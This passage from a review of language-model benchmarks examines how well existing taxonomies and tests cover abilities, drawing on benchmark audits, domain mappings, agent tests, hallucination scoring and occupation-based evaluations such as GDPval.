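To rule this out, Wu and colleagues used one task's signature to predict scores on another task. The error was 22.3 points, compared with 2.1 when each signature predicted its own task. They conclude that signatures are specific to their tasks. But overfitting would produce both figures. The 2.1-point error is far below the 7.6-point error for models left out of the fit, so it probably reflects a fit to the same models that determined the signature. The 22.3-point error is worse than guessing the average, which can easily happen when a regression has nearly as many predictors as models.

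Signatures built from Dolma, another large text collection, gave a very similar pattern of overlaps (a correlation of 0.895 with the original), and two other ways of choosing positions gave moderately similar patterns (about 0.76). These results show that the overlaps don't depend much on the choice of text. They provide little evidence about the choice of models, because the same models supplied the scores each time. A stronger test would be to build the signatures from two separate groups of models and check whether the same benchmarks overlap in both.

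## Which abilities do the taxonomies leave out?

If no benchmark tests whether a model keeps a promise it made a week earlier, factor analysis won't reveal that ability, however many models the researchers include.

An ability can go untested in three ways. The taxonomy may have no category for it, as MMLU has no subject for booking a flight. The category may exist but contain very few tests. Or the category may have plenty of tests that all cover the same part of it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand because contestants can't use calculators. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

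Readers can spot only missing categories from a taxonomy's list of category names. To find the other gaps, they have to count the tests in each category and look at what those tests require.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, which left 522. Then 29 specialists kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded which ability its authors wanted to measure, how they defined it, what tasks they chose and how they scored the answers. A second reviewer repeated the work for 46 papers. The two agreed only moderately (average kappa of 0.524 across 30 questions), so the percentages are approximate.

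Reasoning accounted for 18.5% of the benchmarks (about 82). Alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as people want, accounted for 8.1%, and code generation for 5.7%. These shares don't prove that reasoning gets too much attention, since nobody has worked out what its share should be.

Having 82 reasoning benchmarks doesn't show that reasoning is well covered. Only 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they measured, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about 37% of all the benchmarks have a contested definition. Many of the reasoning benchmarks may have been written by authors who had logic puzzles in mind, so the 82 may not include causal reasoning.

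Most of the benchmarks (61.2%) target a composite ability. "Agentic capabilities", for example, require a model both to work out what the user intends and to produce structured output. A benchmark that reports one score for a composite ability can omit a part without anyone noticing, so the review advises measuring the parts separately.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English question into a correct database query. Artificial tasks (40.7%) and exam-style questions or similar stand-ins for real tasks (36.9%) were much more common, and some benchmarks mixed several types. These figures are probably out of date, because the review ends in 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Since then, companies have released several of the main tests of real work.

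### Which abilities do researchers study?

Fang and colleagues counted papers instead of benchmarks. They screened 31,505 papers from four conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used the 14 domains of their taxonomy to label the 15,934 that focused on language models. Three language models labelled every paper independently. A majority vote settled most cases, and a fourth model decided the other 8,583.

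A paper counts as targeting a domain directly if the ability is a central subject of the paper and its claims are supported by evidence such as a dedicated test or experiment. The last two columns of the table show how often the two most common subskills appear among those papers.

| Domain | Papers targeting it directly | Most common subskill | Second most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language meaning | 22.3% | 91.4% | 86.8% |
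| Reasoning | 21.3% | 67.7% | 63.0% |
| Planning and decision-making | 13.5% | 93.0% | 77.8% |
| Perception | 12.3% | 99.2% | 71.0% |
| Memory | 5.7% | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| Attention | 4.5% | 99.3% | 21.9% |
| Language use in context | 3.5% | 97.5% | 67.3% |
| Metacognition | 3.0% | 98.3% | 57.1% |
| Social reasoning and interaction | 1.8% | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| Emotion | 1.0% | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| Theory of mind | 0.7% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
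| Moral reasoning | 0.6% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Cultural competence | 0.6% | 100% | 63.2% |
| Creativity | 0.5% | 100% | 78.7% |

Six domains are below 2%. Excluding the papers that target no domain directly would raise all the percentages somewhat but wouldn't change the order of the domains. There are at least 4,464 such papers, because the published counts of papers with a direct target in each layer add up to only 11,470.

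The mapping measures research attention, not test coverage. A paper on reasoning may propose a new training method and try it on GSM8K without adding a new test. Conversely, one good benchmark for theory of mind could serve every developer who wanted it, and 114 papers targeted that ability directly. The low percentages can't show whether good tests exist for the six domains, but they are a reason to check.

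Researchers seem to rely on language use in context, which includes picking up hints and choosing a suitable tone, much more often than they study it. This ability was a direct target in 560 papers and a supporting or background ability in another 2,192.

The labels have had only a light check. Two cognitive scientists labelled 50 papers, and their choices of domain agreed with a kappa of 0.70, which shows that two experts can apply the definitions fairly consistently. Fang and colleagues report no agreement figure between the experts and the language models, so this check doesn't show whether the models applied the definitions correctly. The sample is also too small to check the rare domains. The six domains below 2% have 827 direct labels between them, so 50 papers would typically include only one or two of those labels unless the researchers deliberately picked more.

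### Does one subskill dominate each domain?

Fang and colleagues warn that some domains only look well covered. They base this warning on one figure, which is that the most common subskill in a domain appears in a median of 97.9% of that domain's papers.

The 97.9% is weak evidence of such gaps, because some subskills are so broad that almost any paper in the domain would involve them. The top subskill in perception is "feature extraction and pattern recognition", and it's hard to think of a paper on perception that involves neither. In creativity it is generating new ideas, and in moral reasoning it is moral judgment. These subskills nearly restate the domain's name, so they would score near 100% even if researchers had studied everything else thoroughly.

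The way the researchers combined labels may have raised the figure further. A domain label needed support from two of the three models, but the researchers pooled the subskills. If pooling means that one model's label was enough, a subskill that each model assigns to 70% of papers would appear in 97.3% of them, assuming the models' labels are independent.

How often the second most common subskill appears is a better sign of whether papers test only one part of an ability than how often the top one does. In ten of the 14 domains, the top subskill appears in at least 90% of papers, but in eight of those ten, a second subskill appears in more than half. In language meaning, for example, the top three subskills each appear in more than 84% of papers. The two exceptions are attention and moral reasoning. Nearly all papers on attention test picking out relevant information, but only 21.9% test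 staying focused over a long period. All papers on moral reasoning test judging a situation, but only 20% test whether a model sticks to its stated principles under pressure. Papers in these two domains do seem to focus on one part of the ability, and both neglected parts matter for a model that works alone for hours.

Memory has a similar gap that the median doesn't show. Its least common subskill is remembering to do something later, such as sending a reminder if an invoice is still unpaid on Friday. This subskill appears in at most 26.7% of papers.

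However, some empty categories should stay empty. The list of 91 subskills includes converting physical signals into neural activity, which a language model doesn't do. If no paper studies this subskill, the problem is that the taxonomy includes it.

### Agents, tools and conversations

Neither MMLU nor FLASK has a category for using a tool, recovering from a failed step or asking a user what they meant. Both give the model one prompt and score one reply, whereas an agent is a model that acts through software over many steps, checking the result of each step before choosing the next. Relabelling the existing items wouldn't add these categories, because the items don't involve these behaviours.

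Current practice has moved a long way from those schemes. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a shift towards agent tasks in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index has four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. In five of the nine tests, which carry 60% of the weight, the model works as an agent.

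One of the five, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks. The model can take up to 500 turns and has to find what it needs among thousands of files, including spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts. Another, AutomationBench-AA, has the model carry out office workflows across simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. A task scores zero if the model breaks something it should have left alone, even if it completes every objective. Nothing in MMLU or FLASK measures that kind of restraint.

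The newer tests also have gaps. In AA-Briefcase, the model can't ask the user questions, and it does each task in a separate run without access to its earlier work. So although the projects last weeks, the test doesn't show whether a model can remember in week three what it decided in week one.

### Knowing when not to answer

A language model that doesn't know a legal deadline should say so, as a lawyer should. But a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero on accuracy, so guessing can raise the model's score and never lower it.

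Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, separate the two. Their benchmark, which they built at Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics. The model gets no tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. A judge model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Three scores follow:

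Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Take two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 83% | −10 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 17% | 30 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish them. It also makes every guess worthwhile, since a wrong guess loses no points. On the index, a guess with probability q of being right changes the number of points by q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so guessing helps only if q is above one half.

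The models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 varied widely in hallucination rate, which is a share of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, at 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate was lower, at 26%.

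Accuracy and guessing can also change by very different amounts. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was 4 points more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. An accuracy table would have shown only the 4-point gain.

The hallucination rate is not useful on its own, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Such a model would also have ranked fourth out of 36 on the index in 2025. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The Intelligence Index therefore counts accuracy and the avoidance of hallucination as separate components.

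Calling the rate a measure of guessing is also partly an interpretation, since a model may answer wrongly because it learned something false and is confident about it. Training it to decline when unsure wouldn't fix such errors.

FLASK's Metacognition skill also rewards admitting ignorance, but only on questions that GPT-4 could not answer. *AA-Omniscience* instead tests this ability on questions that have known answers, which a particular model may not know.

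### Starting from a list of jobs

Comparing a taxonomy with a list that wasn't made for benchmarking makes missing categories easier to spot. Several recent schemes use O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks and activities they involve.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and matched them to O\*NET's task lists. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Other experts in the occupation compare the model's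 work with a professional's without being told which is which.

GDPval adds the job as a category, which a buyer can recognise, and a human standard for comparison. Each judgment covers subject knowledge, skill and format, so it can't show which one caused a loss, but the graders' written reasons help. In 2025, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions.

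Results for a single occupation are noisy. With 30 tasks and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 points, and with the five tasks per occupation in the public set it is about 22 points. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks in 36 more occupations, including bioinformatics and purchasing management. This covers occupations that were missing, but with only about two tasks each.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used O\*NET to audit 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They sampled examples from the benchmarks and had GPT-5 assign each one to job families and work activities. The benchmarks cover 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 work activities (85.4%).

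These figures overstate coverage, because a single example is enough for a category to count. Legal work counts as covered with only 0.3% of the examples. Management has 1.4%, although 88% of its work is digital. Computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of US workers, dominates the benchmarks. Among the activities, getting information and working with computers are heavily overrepresented, and dealing with other people hardly appears. Wang and colleagues think researchers favour work that is easy to specify and check, which would explain why programming tasks are much more common than negotiations.

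They also grade tasks by complexity, the number of distinct steps in the workflow. An agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which its success rate still reaches a chosen threshold, such as 80%. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had no more than six steps, so even job families with some coverage rarely include long tasks. Under this definition, an agent that succeeds on 70% of five-step tasks and, by luck, 82% of six-step tasks has an autonomy level of six, even though it misses the 80% threshold on the shorter tasks.

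*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* uses the same 41 work activities but reaches a different total for how many are covered. It assigns 452 public benchmarks to 24 of the activities and finds none for the other 17, which are physical and managerial. The two audits covered different benchmarks, and one labelled individual tasks while the other labelled whole benchmarks.

The second method can make coverage look better than it is. Nine of the 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others" are versions of MMLU. A multiple-choice question about nursing may test something a carer needs to know, but answering it correctly isn't enough to show that someone can provide care.

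### When is a gap acceptable?

A benchmark for checking contracts doesn't need a category for emotion. Fang and colleagues say that evaluators should aim for explicit coverage that suits the intended use, not equal coverage of all 14 domains. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues similarly tell authors to state the scope of the ability they are measuring and acknowledge what they have excluded.

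Patwardhan and colleagues are clear about what GDPval leaves out, including physical work, communication between people and proprietary software. They add that the prompts supply the full context, which workers often have to find out for themselves, and that models did worse when given less of it. An employer can therefore see that a high GDPval score doesn't show whether a model could handle a vague request from a difficult client.

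Covering every ability would also take a great deal of work. At 80% accuracy, each of the 91 Fudan subskills would need about 100 items for a standard error of 4 percentage points, or 9,100 items in all. That might be manageable for short questions with fixed answers, but not for realistic work. GDPval's public set has 220 tasks, and its designers collected nine expert comparisons per task for each model. At over an hour per comparison, that comes to roughly 2,000 hours of expert time for one model if the experts graded each comparison separately.

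Leaving abilities out is harder to justify when a score has a broad name. Artificial Analysis says that its Intelligence Index mainly tests English text, and that it measures speech and multilingual performance separately. But people often quote the score without the methodology. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in September 2026, and a hospital in Hanoi couldn't tell from that number that the index doesn't cover Vietnamese.
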